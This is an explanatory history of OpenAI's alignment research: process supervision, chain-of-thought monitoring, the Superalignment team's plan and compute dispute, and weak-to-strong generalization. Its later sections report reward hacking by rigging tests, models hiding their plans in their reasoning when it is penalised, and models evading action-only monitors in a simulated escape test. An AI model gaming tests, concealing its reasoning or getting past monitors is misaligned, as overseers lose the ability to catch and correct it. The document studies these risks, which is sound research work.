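2. That leaves 1/4.

The answer is correct, but crossing out digits is not a valid way to simplify a fraction. The same method turns 13/39 into 1/9, when it should be 1/3.

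Outcome supervision is feedback on the final answer only, so it would mark this solution correct. A reward model trained on many such marks might give digit-cancelling a good score, and a language model trained against that reward model would do more of it. Process supervision is feedback on each step, so it would mark the first step wrong.

Real models make errors like this. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that was asked how many face masks a man uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model correctly worked out that he uses six a day. It then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and doubled the six to get the correct answer, 12.

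The safety worry concerns tasks where a bad method produces a better score. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind imagine an assistant trained to maximise its users' satisfaction, which might learn to nudge people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead judged each action by itself, the assistant would get no reward for an action's later effect on users' preferences. But the judges would have to understand the actions, and on difficult work they would need help, perhaps from AI critiques like those OpenAI tried in 2022.

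### How the step-by-step reward model worked

OpenAI published its main study of process supervision, *Let's Verify Step by Step*, in May 2023. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 before RLHF and tested it on MATH, a set of competition problems much harder than GSM8K. They fine-tuned the model on mathematical text and taught it to start each step on a new line.

Labelers then read GPT-4's solutions and marked each step positive if it was correct and made progress, neutral if it was correct but got no closer to the answer, and negative if it was wrong or unreasonable. They could see the right final answer but not a worked solution, because seeing one might have biased them towards its method. To qualify for the main phase, labelers had to agree with the researchers at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions.

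In that phase the labelers stopped at the first bad step, so outcome and process supervision both show that every step of a correct solution is fine and that an incorrect solution contains a mistake, but only process supervision shows where the mistake is. This matters most on hard problems, where nearly every attempt contains an error and a reward model therefore learns very little from another attempt being marked wrong.

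The reward model learned to estimate the probability that each step was correct. To score a whole solution, the team multiplied these probabilities:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here p₁ is the probability that the first step is correct, and n is the number of steps. Suppose GPT-4 writes three solutions to a problem, with these invented probabilities:

| Solution | Probability that each step is correct | Score |
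|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95, 0.90, 0.95 | 0.81 |
| B | 0.99, 0.30, 0.99 | 0.29 |
| C | 0.97 for each of ten steps | 0.74 |

The reward model gives A the highest score. B loses because one of its steps is doubtful, however good the other two are. C also loses, even though each of its steps is more likely to be right than any step in A, because multiplying the probabilities slightly favours short solutions. C would have won if each solution were scored by its weakest step. On the real test, the two rules worked almost equally well, with 78.2% of the problems solved by multiplying and 77.6% by using the weakest step.

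### What process supervision gained

GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and Lightman and colleagues compared three ways of choosing one.

| How the solution was chosen | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Process-supervised reward model | 78.2% |
| Outcome-supervised reward model | 72.4% |
| Majority vote (the most common final answer) | 69.6% |

The process-supervised model's lead grew as the number of solutions to choose from rose. On the easiest problems, the outcome-supervised model got slightly worse with more solutions, apparently because it rated some incorrect ones too highly, while the process-supervised model did not get worse. The process-supervised model also did best on more than 200 questions from science and mathematics exams too recent to be in GPT-4's training data. It solved 72.9% of them, compared with 63.8% for outcome supervision and 61.3% for the majority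 vote.

The reward model still made mistakes. In one problem, Alice moves a random ball from her bag to Bob's, Bob moves one back, and the solver must find the probability that the bags end up as they began. GPT-4 counted five ways for this to happen, and the reward model accepted the solution. The correct count is ten, because Bob has two balls of the matching colour to choose from.

OpenAI released the training labels as PRM800K, which contains about 800,000 judgments of single steps in 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. To avoid wasting labelers' time on obvious errors, the team mostly showed them solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from the latest reward model, which meant that each contained at least one mistake the model had missed. Lightman and colleagues estimated that choosing examples this way, a form of active learning, made the labels 2.6 times as useful.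 The estimate comes from a simulation in which their large reward model did the labeling, so it does not directly measure how much human work the method saves.

### DeepMind's more even result

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind, including Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI, had compared the two kinds of supervision on GSM8K six months earlier. The two produced similar results on final answers but differed on reasoning, which the researchers measured by having people check the steps of solutions whose final answers were correct.

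| Training method | How the solution was chosen | Wrong final answers | Faulty reasoning among correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Outcome-supervised reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Outcome-supervised reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
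| Imitation of human solutions | Process-supervised reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Imitating a full human solution counts as process supervision here, because the model learns from every step. The figures for faulty reasoning are rough because raters often disagreed. The 11.4% figure, for instance, would be 4.8% if an error counted only when both raters found it, and 18.0% if one rater was enough.

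Surprisingly, the outcome-supervised reward model agreed with people's judgments of the steps 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspected that recognising a sound step was easier for the model than working out the answer, so it had learned to check steps without being trained to. They warned that this might be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer.

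Lightman and colleagues attributed the difference between the two studies' results to the amount of feedback. DeepMind had fewer than 10,000 step labels. In OpenAI's own experiments, a small amount of process supervision did about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, and process supervision did better as the data grew. Their explanation is plausible, but OpenAI also used harder problems and a stronger model, which may also have contributed to the difference.

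### Did the safer method cost nothing?

RLHF had sometimes carried an alignment tax, a loss of performance from making a model safer. Lightman and colleagues wrote that process supervision had a negative alignment tax, meaning that the safer method also performed better. OpenAI hoped this would encourage other developers to adopt it. In its announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), OpenAI claimed a negative tax only for mathematics.

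There is good evidence that process supervision outperforms outcome supervision. The main comparison was uneven, because the outcome-supervised model was trained on about ten times as many solutions, while the process-supervised one was trained on a selection of hard cases. The team therefore repeated the comparison with small models trained on the same solutions, using the large reward model in place of human labelers. Process supervision did better at every amount of data. It also beat a stricter kind of outcome supervision that approved a solution only if the large reward model approved every step. Correct answers reached through faulty reasoning can't explain that result, so labels showing where the mistake was must have helped.

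But process supervision needed a large team of people to label the steps, whereas a program can check the final answers to mathematics problems at almost no cost. Lightman and colleagues replied that most fields have no answer key, so a judge has to look for the first mistake anyway. This is a reasonable point, but it means the method is least attractive in mathematics, the only field where OpenAI had shown that it worked.

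The evidence on safety is much weaker. OpenAI's test counted final answers, so the 78.2% includes any correct answers reached through faulty reasoning, and nobody reported how often the chosen solutions were sound throughout. DeepMind's study is better evidence on that point. OpenAI also says in its announcement that process supervision "directly trains the model" to produce reasoning that people endorse, but in the experiment only the reward model learned from the step labels. GPT-4 wrote the solutions without training on the rewards. The researchers deliberately left that training for later, so they could not tell whether it would make a model reason better or just teach it to write steps that look right.

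### The people who went on to build o1

The reasoning model o1 followed in September 2024. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), it placed among the top 500 US students on a qualifying exam for the USA Mathematical Olympiad.

"Let's Verify Step by Step" had ten authors, and OpenAI's credits for o1 list four of them as foundational contributors: Hunter Lightman, Vineet Kosaraju, Karl Cobbe and Ilya Sutskever. A fifth, Bowen Baker, is listed as a contributor. Sutskever had left the company in May 2024. Two other authors, Jan Leike and John Schulman, had also left by the end of that summer and are not in the credits.

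The 2021 verifier paper is connected to o1 just as strongly, through its co-authors Jerry Tworek, who was o1's overall leader, and Mark Chen and Łukasz Kaiser, who were also among the project's leaders. The DeepMind study is connected through Francis Song, a foundational contributor to o1, and Jonathan Uesato, who worked on the evaluations of dangerous capabilities.

This is unusually strong evidence of shared staff, but it does not show that OpenAI used step-by-step rewards to train o1. OpenAI (2024) says in o1's system card that it trained the model with "large-scale reinforcement learning" to write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. The company has not said that it rewarded the individual steps.

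Lightman's account suggests that o1 was a new approach. In the Sequoia Capital podcast *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, he said he had spent most of his two and a half years at OpenAI trying to make models better at mathematics. His team had built several "bespoke systems" for this, but a model trained with the o1 method later outscored them all. The 2023 system fits that description, though he did not say whether it was one of them.

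The model often detected its own errors, went back and tried another approach. This convinced Lightman, who had doubted that he would ever see a language model do it. The 2023 scoring rule would probably have discouraged this behavior, because one wrong step lowers the score of the whole solution even if the model later corrects it. If OpenAI used feedback on individual steps to train o1, it would have needed a different rule.

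OpenAI continued its mathematics work after o1. Alex Wei, one of o1's core contributors, told *Scientific American* that he was on an OpenAI team called MathGen, and described preparing a model for the International Mathematical Olympiad. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presented an unreleased model's results on open research problems.

### Safety research or capabilities research?

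OpenAI presented process supervision as alignment research, and two of the 2023 paper's authors, Leike and Sutskever, were about to lead the company's largest alignment project. Before that paper, Uesato and colleagues had already explained how judging a model's actions instead of the results could remove its incentive to manipulate the people who rate it.

On LessWrong, a commenter on a copy of *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* objected that the experiments were about drawing out capabilities and were relevant to safety only by analogy. The objection is right about the experiments, which measured how many problems GPT-4 got right. The safety benefit was a prediction about models that nobody had yet trained. The page for Lightman's 2023 talk of the same title describes his research interest as "improving reasoning and reliability", which covers both capabilities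 and safety.

The project is most fairly described as capabilities research with a serious safety idea behind it. The capabilities work clearly prospered, as its authors went on to build OpenAI's reasoning models. The safety idea was to train a model to reason only in ways people have approved, but there is no public evidence that any product uses it. The earlier argument over RLHF was similar, except that RLHF at least made ChatGPT refuse some harmful requests.

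### Why OpenAI did not train o1's reasoning to look good

In 2023 OpenAI wanted to reward reasoning that people approved of. A year later it decided not to train o1's hidden reasoning to follow its content policies or please users. It hoped to read that reasoning one day for signs that the model was manipulating someone, and wrote that for this to work "the model must have freedom to express its thoughts in ...". In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison quotes the passage and complains that developers had to pay for reasoning they could not see. OpenAI hid the reasoning partly because uncensored text might be unfit to show users, but it also admitted to commercial motives.

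The argument for leaving a model's reasoning alone is that penalising what it writes there may teach it to hide its plans. Suppose a model learning to write software sometimes cheats by rigging the tests that check its code. A developer reads "let's rig the test" in its reasoning and starts penalising such statements. The model can avoid the penalty by not cheating, or by cheating without writing it down. Cheating without writing it down still earns the reward for passing the test, so training may well favour it. If the developer scores only the result, the model gains nothing by keeping its plan out of the reasoning.

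This does not directly contradict the 2023 paper. Someone marking a line of algebra wrong is checking what is on the page, but penalising a suspicious thought may change what the model writes without changing what it does. OpenAI did still shape o1's reasoning to some extent, using a method called deliberative alignment to teach it to think about its safety rules.

But the two policies are in tension. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) list process supervision among the things that could make reasoning less useful to a monitor. Even training a model to reason briefly or in a certain style might make the text a less faithful record of how it reaches decisions. They cite work by Bowen Baker, a senior author of their paper who had also contributed to the 2023 paper and to o1. Sutskever and Schulman endorsed the 2025 paper.

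Korbak and colleagues did not want to ban process supervision. They thought it might make models reason more safely and help people supervise tasks that are hard to evaluate. They wrote that a developer could reasonably accept reasoning that was slightly harder to monitor in exchange for a large improvement in alignment.

Google later ran the experiment by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. The model openly discussed shortcuts 61% less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone judging the run by the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working better than it was.

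### How long the reasoning will stay readable

Leaving the reasoning alone helps only if the model writes down what matters. Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why it might. First, models learn from human writing and tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't have to. Second, long chains of reasoning require it. Nearly all leading models are transformers, networks that pass information through a fixed number of layers for each piece of text they produce. A long chain of reasoning doesn't fit into one pass, so the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, much as a person does long division on paper.

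Necessity is safer to rely on, because a model that detects monitoring could drop the habit. But a harmful act that takes little thought may not appear in the text at all, and a model could in principle use ordinary words with a private meaning.

Reading a model's reasoning has been useful so far, since models often state plainly that they plan to cheat. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reported that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only a model's actions and final outputs.

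The advantage may be shrinking, however. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that the newest models increasingly solve hard problems with no visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning reveals when asked to. The institute did not think any other method could fully replace reading a model's reasoning yet. In one test, it told models to break out of a weakly secured simulated environment, and recent models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions.

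Some researchers now want to train the reasoning after all, to make models easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that models can learn to write reasoning that makes their behaviour easier to predict, even models whose reasoning had become less informative. It treats missing information as the most urgent problem, because no monitor can find what the model never wrote down. The method rewards informative reasoning, whereas OpenAI's 2023 reward model scored reasoning for correctness. Nobody yet knows whether the improvement would last through further training, or hold up in a model that was trying to hide something.

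## The Superalignment team's plan, computing budget and grants, July 2023 to May 2024

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to align superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, which did not yet exist. OpenAI's plan, described in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), was to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then use vast amounts of computing power to have it do most of the remaining research.

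The final step of OpenAI's August 2022 plan was already to have AI systems do alignment research. The new project added a deadline, a staff and a budget. In the podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), Leike said that by mid-2025 the team should know which techniques to use, so that most of the remaining work was engineering. By mid-2026 it should have mostly finished the automated researcher, leaving a year to use it to work on aligning superintelligence. He said that if AI progressed too slowly for that, the project would take longer, but the problem would also be less urgent. The team had already tried to get help from GPT-4, but it was not smart enough to help much.

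The team started with about 20 people, and Leike doubted that it would ever pass 100. It grew out of the half of OpenAI's old alignment team that worked on future problems. The other half had worked on aligning GPT-4. After ChatGPT's success, that kind of work spread to many other teams and probably involved more than a hundred people. So by mid-2023 OpenAI no longer depended on Leike's group to align its products, but the group was also less involved with the products that made money.

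### Why automate the research?

RLHF depends on human judgment, which does not get better as AI improves. Leike told 80,000 Hours that the method already goes wrong whenever the judge and the model have different information. Training rewards the model for repeating the judge's false beliefs, and it may teach the model to leave out facts, in biology for example, that the judge doesn't know.

Leike did not know how to align a system vastly smarter than people, and thought that perhaps nobody alive could work it out. But he thought it would be much easier to align the next model, which would be only somewhat better than the current one. If people could align that model well enough to trust its research, it could help them align its successor, and so on up to superintelligence. His team's job was to make an AI researcher trustworthy, not to make AI good at research in general, since he expected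 that to happen anyway.

The gain would depend on automating nearly everything. Suppose AI takes over a fraction f of the work and people spend no time on that part. Each researcher's output is then multiplied by:

1 / (1 − f)

Leike aimed to automate at least 99% of alignment research. Automating 90% of the work would multiply output by ten, 99% by a hundred, and 99.9% by a thousand. He expected the wider field to automate the running of experiments, and wanted his team to focus on vaguer tasks, such as deciding which experiments were worth running. He could also accept a large alignment tax (the performance lost or extra resources needed to make a model aligned), because an automated researcher used only inside OpenAI would not have to compete with other companies' chatbots.

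### Training, checking and attacking the model

The Superalignment team planned to develop a training method that worked on tasks people struggle to judge, check the resulting model, and then test the whole procedure by deliberately training bad models.

The team's main tool for training was scalable oversight. Leike wanted to try all the proposed versions, including debate, and measure which worked best. One test was to plant a bug in some code and see whether a person with an AI assistant could find it, much as OpenAI had done with flawed summaries in 2022. This test doesn't need an expert to supply the right answer, but the judge must know something about the subject. When the team tried giving AI help to people who couldn't program, those people didn't know what to ask.

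People would still be unable to check everything, so the team also studied generalization, or how a model applies what it has learned to cases it was not trained on. A model that has learned "don't write bugs" and one that has learned "don't write bugs that people find" behave identically when a competent person is checking their work. To study the difference, the researchers classed questions as easy if a small model answered them correctly. They could then train a large model on only the easy questions and test it on the hard ones. Collin Burns led this work, which produced the team's first paper, on weak models supervising stronger ones, in December 2023.

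To check its models, the team planned to automate the search for bad behaviour and for suspicious patterns inside the model. Leike insisted on keeping these checks out of training because a model trained to pass them might only learn to hide its deception. OpenAI later avoided similar training on o1's reasoning for much the same reason. Leike also suggested training one model with scalable oversight and another with the generalization methods, then having each check the other's answers.

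In the stress tests, the most unusual part of the plan, the team would train a model to lie consistently in pursuit of a harmless goal, such as running a computer command that does nothing, and see whether the other methods caught it. Leike compared this to hiring someone to break into your building just to shake your hand. He would not train a model to copy itself out of the lab, because it might succeed. A key measurement would be how much help the model needed before it could fool everyone.

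In a LessWrong discussion of the announcement, *Introducing Superalignment*, a participant who used "we" when describing the plans guessed that scalable oversight would provide much, but not all, of what was needed to align a roughly human-level automated researcher.

### Trusting the AI that does the aligning

The obvious objection is that the plan seems to require solving alignment first. An AI that can solve alignment has to be creative, able to plan, and very good at thinking about how AI systems go wrong. Filan pointed out that such a system already sounds dangerous, and asked what would be left to solve once OpenAI had made it safe. *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, a commentary that praised OpenAI's account of the problem, objected that an AI able to do alignment research at a human level could just as easily do research that makes AI more powerful.

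Leike himself called the plan "somewhat crazy", but he replied that the system would not need long-term goals, because people could give it small tasks, such as suggesting the next experiment after a paper, and combine the results. Filan doubted this, since choosing the next experiment well requires some idea of the whole project. Leike answered that the instructions could supply that context, while training rewarded the system only for suggestions that looked good to a person.

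He argued that capabilities and alignment research would both benefit from automation, but that alignment, which had far fewer people, would gain more. He added that a more powerful successor would take months to train and that researchers could use the existing system in the meantime. Above all, he again relied on the claim that research is easier to judge than to do.

The reply about small tasks is probably the weakest. Leike cited OpenAI's process supervision as a way to train a model on short steps, but conceded that it was "very unclear" whether this could compete with rewarding a model for the final result of a long task. OpenAI has never said that it used step-by-step rewards for o1. If the most capable models come from training on long tasks, a safety team that trains its assistant only on short ones will have a weaker assistant than everyone else has.

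The objection is still unresolved. Geoffrey Irving, who had started OpenAI's language work with RLHF and now runs a safety nonprofit called Resolution, discussed it in a June 2026 interview with Tom Reed for the 80,000 Hours podcast. By then, the leading companies had broadly similar plans for controlling superintelligence. Irving thought these plans could work but that nobody had a strong argument that they would.

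Leike was more worried about not knowing how aligned a system was than about failing to improve its alignment. He described to Filan a hypothetical company whose model is "probably fine" and would earn a billion dollars a week. Some experts ask for a week's delay, their tests are inconclusive, and they ask for another week. In the summer of 2023, he told 80,000 Hours that OpenAI's nonprofit board could refuse to release a model whatever the commercial reasons for releasing it. A few months later, the board fired Sam Altman, and a staff revolt brought him back.

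### A fifth of the compute

OpenAI worded its promise of computing power in two ways on the same page. At the top, it said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it promised the same share "over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence. It is unclear from the second version whether the team would have a fifth of the machines throughout those years or receive that amount in instalments.

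OpenAI promised the project 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, which Leike said included everything it had ordered. If the company's total later grew fivefold, that amount would be 4% of the new total. The South China Morning Post's headline left out the date limit and described the project as using a fifth of OpenAI's computing power.

Leike said the figure was meant to be large enough to show that OpenAI was serious, while leaving enough compute to train leading models. He thought it might exceed all other investment in alignment combined, and he was confident of getting more if the team found a good use for it. But he said the compute was for solving the problem and not necessarily for his team, since other groups might scale up its methods. The announcement also said that OpenAI expected "many teams to contribute".

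The computing budget mattered because the team's strategy depended on turning computing power into alignment research. The team could use more computing power to produce better critiques, examine every part of a large model, and eventually run the automated researcher.

Sutskever and Leike both left OpenAI in mid-May 2024, and the company disbanded the team. On 17 May Leike wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had been "sailing against the wind". He added that they were sometimes "struggling for compute", which made the research harder and harder to do.

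Four days later, Fortune published *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), which cited half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. They said the team had never received anything close to 20%. It got a much smaller share through the company's normal budget, which OpenAI reviewed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between reviews, but management routinely refused. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions.

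One source told Kahn that OpenAI had never explained how to calculate the 20%. The source gave three possible readings. They differ a lot, as an invented example with 10,000 chips shows. (A chip-year is one chip running for a year.)

| Reading | Chips in each of years 1 to 3 | Chips in year 4 | Total chip-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 2,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| 5% every year | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
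| 1% for three years, the rest in the fourth | 100 | 1,700 | 2,000 |

OpenAI clearly broke its promise on the first reading, but on the last it owed the team very little compute in the first year, so a small budget in May 2024 would not have been a breach. There was also a sensible argument for starting slowly, because Leike had said in 2023 that the team still had a lot to work out about how to spend the compute wisely. But that doesn't explain why managers kept refusing the team's requests for more compute when it was far below its share. If OpenAI planned to deliver most of the compute later, it had apparently not told the team.

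Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. They may also have resented how the team ended. But there were six of them, and Leike had also said publicly that the team was short of compute. The sources disagreed mainly about when the trouble started. Five said it got worse after the board tried to remove Altman in November 2023, a move Sutskever had supported, while one said it had been there from the beginning.

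Sutskever never returned to work after Altman's reinstatement and had no further part in directing the team. The sources said he was the only member with enough influence to win arguments over its compute. This is strong evidence that the project depended on one leader. The company's public promise did not secure the team's computing budget after he stopped working, and if the dissenting source is right, the budget had not been secure while he was there either.

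OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had answered Leike on X by thanking him and writing that the company needed to "keep elevating" its safety work. They emphasized rigorous testing of models under development. The parts of their answer that Kahn reports do not address the 20%. OpenAI could have settled much of the dispute by saying how much compute it had used on the problem, inside the team and elsewhere.

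### Ten million dollars for outside researchers

To involve outside researchers, OpenAI also launched a $10 million grant programme on 14 December 2023 with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. According to OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants*, academic laboratories, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply for between $100,000 and $2 million, and graduate students for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half of it a stipend and half for computing and research costs.

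Applicants needed no experience in alignment, and OpenAI said it was especially keen to attract newcomers. They had until 18 February 2024, and OpenAI promised an answer within four weeks of that date. The topics closely followed the team's own plan:

- how strong models generalize from weak supervision
- interpretability, including the possibility of an AI lie detector
- scalable oversight
- other subjects such as honesty, resistance to attack, and whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches its answers

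OpenAI did not say how it and Schmidt divided the cost. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants* wrote that at least half the money came from Schmidt Futures, Schmidt's philanthropic organisation, while OpenAI publicised and ran the programme. If so, OpenAI paid no more than $5 million. In For Our Posterity's *Superalignment Fast Grants*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a team member who helped set up the grants, thanked Schmidt for his support but gave no figures.

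OpenAI had also planned more than $2 million in prizes, which Burns mentioned in a talk in December 2023. It dropped the prizes and moved the money into the Fast Grants, according to a note on the page for the talk, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, 2023).

*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), which credits the programme, studies the subject Leike had described the summer before. Its researchers trained a reward model on easier competition mathematics problems and then used it to judge solutions to harder ones. The reward model was useful on the harder problems too, both for picking the best of many solutions and for training a model by reinforcement learning. This supports the hope that people could supervise the part of a task they understand and rely on generalization for the rest. But the harder problems still had known answers, and no model in the experiment was trying to deceive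 the reward model.

The grant probably did not make this paper possible. The paper came out in March 2024, within weeks of the application deadline, so most of the work was probably already under way. Its researchers also thank a Microsoft programme, Google and the US National Science Foundation for support. The grant's effect is more likely to show in later work by these researchers and other recipients.

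By then the programme had lost its sponsors inside OpenAI. Leike, Sutskever and Burns were among the staff credited on the announcement, and OpenAI disbanded the team behind the programme three months after applications closed.

In 2026, OpenAI committed $7.5 million (£5.6 million) to the Alignment Project, a research programme led by the UK AI Security Institute, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*. The programme had more than £27 million in total funding. Its first round supported 60 projects in eight countries, and the institute planned a second for that summer. Researchers receive money, mentorship and access to computing power.

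OpenAI probably contributed more to the Alignment Project than it had to the Fast Grants in 2023, when Schmidt shared the cost, though the company had also grown a great deal. The bigger change was who made the decisions. OpenAI had chosen the Fast Grants' topics to match its own team's research, whereas the institute selects the Alignment Project's recipients, and OpenAI says it has no influence over this. If OpenAI withdrew, the project would lose about a fifth of its funding but keep the people who run it.

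## Can a weak supervisor train a stronger model? December 2023

OpenAI released the Superalignment team's first paper on 14 December 2023, the day it announced the grants. Burns and 11 colleagues, including Leike and Sutskever, wanted to run experiments on how people could supervise AI much smarter than themselves, although such AI did not exist yet.

OpenAI's team studied this question by analogy, using a small language model in place of human supervisors and a larger one in place of a superhuman AI. The small model labelled data, and the team trained the large model on those labels. If the large model outperformed its supervisor, the team called the result weak-to-strong generalization.

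A large model could do better than its weak supervisor, rather than copy its mistakes, because it may already know things it couldn't learn from the supervisor's labels. A model that can write a million lines of complicated code has probably also learned to tell whether the code does what the user asked, even if no person can check. The supervisor would then only need to make clear which question the model should answer.

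### Measuring the gap

For each task, the team took three steps:

1. They fine-tuned the small model on half of the training data, using the correct labels, and had it label the other half. Its own test result is the weak score.
2. They fine-tuned the large model on the small model's labels. Its test result is the weak-to-strong score.
3. They fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its test result is the strong ceiling, an estimate of the best the large model can do.

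They then calculated how much of the distance between the small model and the ceiling the weak labels had covered:

performance gap recovered = (weak-to-strong score − weak score) / (strong ceiling − weak score)

Suppose the small model scores 60, and the large model scores 75 when trained on the small model's labels and 80 when trained on correct ones. The large model has gained 15 of a possible 20 points, so it has recovered 75% of the gap. At 0% it would be no better than its supervisor, and at 100% the weak labels would have worked as well as correct ones.

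The measure is a ratio, so it means little when the weak score and the ceiling are nearly equal. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports one value of 1,537.5%.

The models OpenAI used all came from the GPT-4 family and had not been through RLHF. The largest took about ten million times as much computing power in its initial training as the smallest. A "GPT-2-level" supervisor was a small model from this family, not GPT-2 itself.

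### Language, chess and ChatGPT's preference data

The first results came from plain fine-tuning, with nothing added to help the large model see past its supervisor's errors.

| Task | What the model had to do | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Answer yes-or-no questions on subjects such as science, ethics and sentiment | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest models |
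| Chess puzzles | Find the best move | Near 0% with the weakest supervisors, and sometimes over 40% when the two models were close in size |
| ChatGPT reward modelling | Predict which of two replies a person preferred | Usually about 10%, and almost never over 20% |

The large model outperformed its supervisor in nearly every case. But the trends with model size matter more than the averages, since a superhuman model might be much further ahead of its supervisors than GPT-4 was of the small models. Larger models recovered more of the gap on the language benchmarks but less of it in chess.

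The poor result on reward modelling matters most for OpenAI's practice, because the data came from the comparisons used to train ChatGPT's reward models. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably work badly on superhuman models without further research. They could not explain why reward modelling had gone so much worse than the language benchmarks.

The OpenAI researchers also did not train a chatbot against the reward model, so they did not find out how badly over-optimisation would affect the chatbot. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) reports results from reinforcement learning on a weak model's scores. Training on the weak scores recovered 8% of the gap to training on an expert model's scores for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and 39% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, which was learning to write plans for alignment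 experiments.

### Letting the strong model keep its own answers

The large models learned some of their supervisors' errors. When a model was much stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy on the correct labels often rose at first and then fell before the model had seen all the training data once. On the language benchmarks, stopping training when accuracy peaked would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the performance gap. But finding that peak requires correct labels, which nobody would have for a superhuman model's hardest work.

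The team's most successful remedy was an auxiliary confidence loss, an extra term in the training objective that rewards the large model for standing by its own answers. In effect, it changes the label the model trains on:

training label = (1 − α) × weak label + α × strong model's own answer

The weak label is a probability, such as a 30% chance that a statement is true. The strong model's own answer is its current prediction rounded to 0 or 1, and α sets how much that answer counts. For the largest models, α rose from 0 to 0.75 over the first fifth of training.

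Suppose the small model gives a statement a 30% chance of being true, while the large model gives it 90%, which rounds to 1. With α at 0.75, the training label is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825. The large model can therefore keep answering "true", whereas plain fine-tuning would push it towards 0.3 and so towards answering "false".

When the smallest model supervised GPT-4, the confidence loss raised the median recovery on the language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The paper's introduction gives a higher starting figure, about 50%, for GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level supervisor. In OpenAI's announcement, Burns and colleagues wrote that the resulting model performed at a level between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

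The method also reinforces the large model's confident mistakes. It slightly hurt performance when the two models were close in size, and it did not work on ChatGPT's preference data. It also relied on half of the benchmarks' correct answers being "yes", which let the team set the rounding threshold so that half of the model's answers were "yes" too. That is practical only when there are a few possible answers and someone knows roughly how common each one is.

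### Closing the gap in small steps

The team also tested bootstrapping, a simple version of Leike's plan to have each model help align the next. The smallest model labelled data to train a somewhat larger one, which labelled new data for a larger one still, and so on up to the largest model after three rounds.

Bootstrapping, on which the team's whole strategy depended, clearly helped in chess. When the weak model supervised the strong one directly, accuracy levelled off as the gap between them grew, but it kept rising when training went through intermediate models in small steps. In early tests, however, bootstrapping brought only small gains on the language benchmarks and none on reward modelling. It seems to help only where supervising across a large gap does particular harm.

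Another method did help with reward modelling. The team first trained the large model to predict the text of ChatGPT conversations, without telling it which replies people had preferred. This raised the recovery by about 10 to 20 percentage points, and recovery reached 30% to 40% when the team also stopped training at the ideal moment. However, some of the replies came from people or stronger models, so the text may have given the large model help that no one could give a superhuman model.

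### Two reasons the analogy may be too kind

Burns and colleagues named two ways in which their experiments were probably easier than the real problem.

The first is imitation. A superhuman model trained on human writing will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, so it may learn to repeat their errors instead of giving its own best answer. GPT-4 had no comparable training in predicting the answers of small language models. In the experiments, larger student models copied their supervisors' mistakes less than smaller students did, but this is encouraging only if it also holds for human mistakes.

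The team tested an extreme case by adding the small model's verdict to every question, so that the large model could imitate its supervisor just by repeating the verdict. With plain fine-tuning, the average recovery fell from about 20% to almost exactly zero. With the confidence loss, it fell from about 80% to about 5%.

The kind of error in the labels matters as well as the number. When the team replaced the small model's errors with the same number of random ones, the large model could be far more accurate than its labels, because random errors have no pattern to learn. When all the errors fell on the longest questions, the large model learned to repeat them much faster. Human errors often follow a pattern too, such as ChatGPT's trainers preferring longer answers.

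The other caveat is that GPT-4's initial training data included people answering questions much like those in the benchmarks, so the weak labels may only have drawn out human-level answers the model had learned from that data. No such examples would exist for superhuman abilities, which may therefore be harder to draw out.

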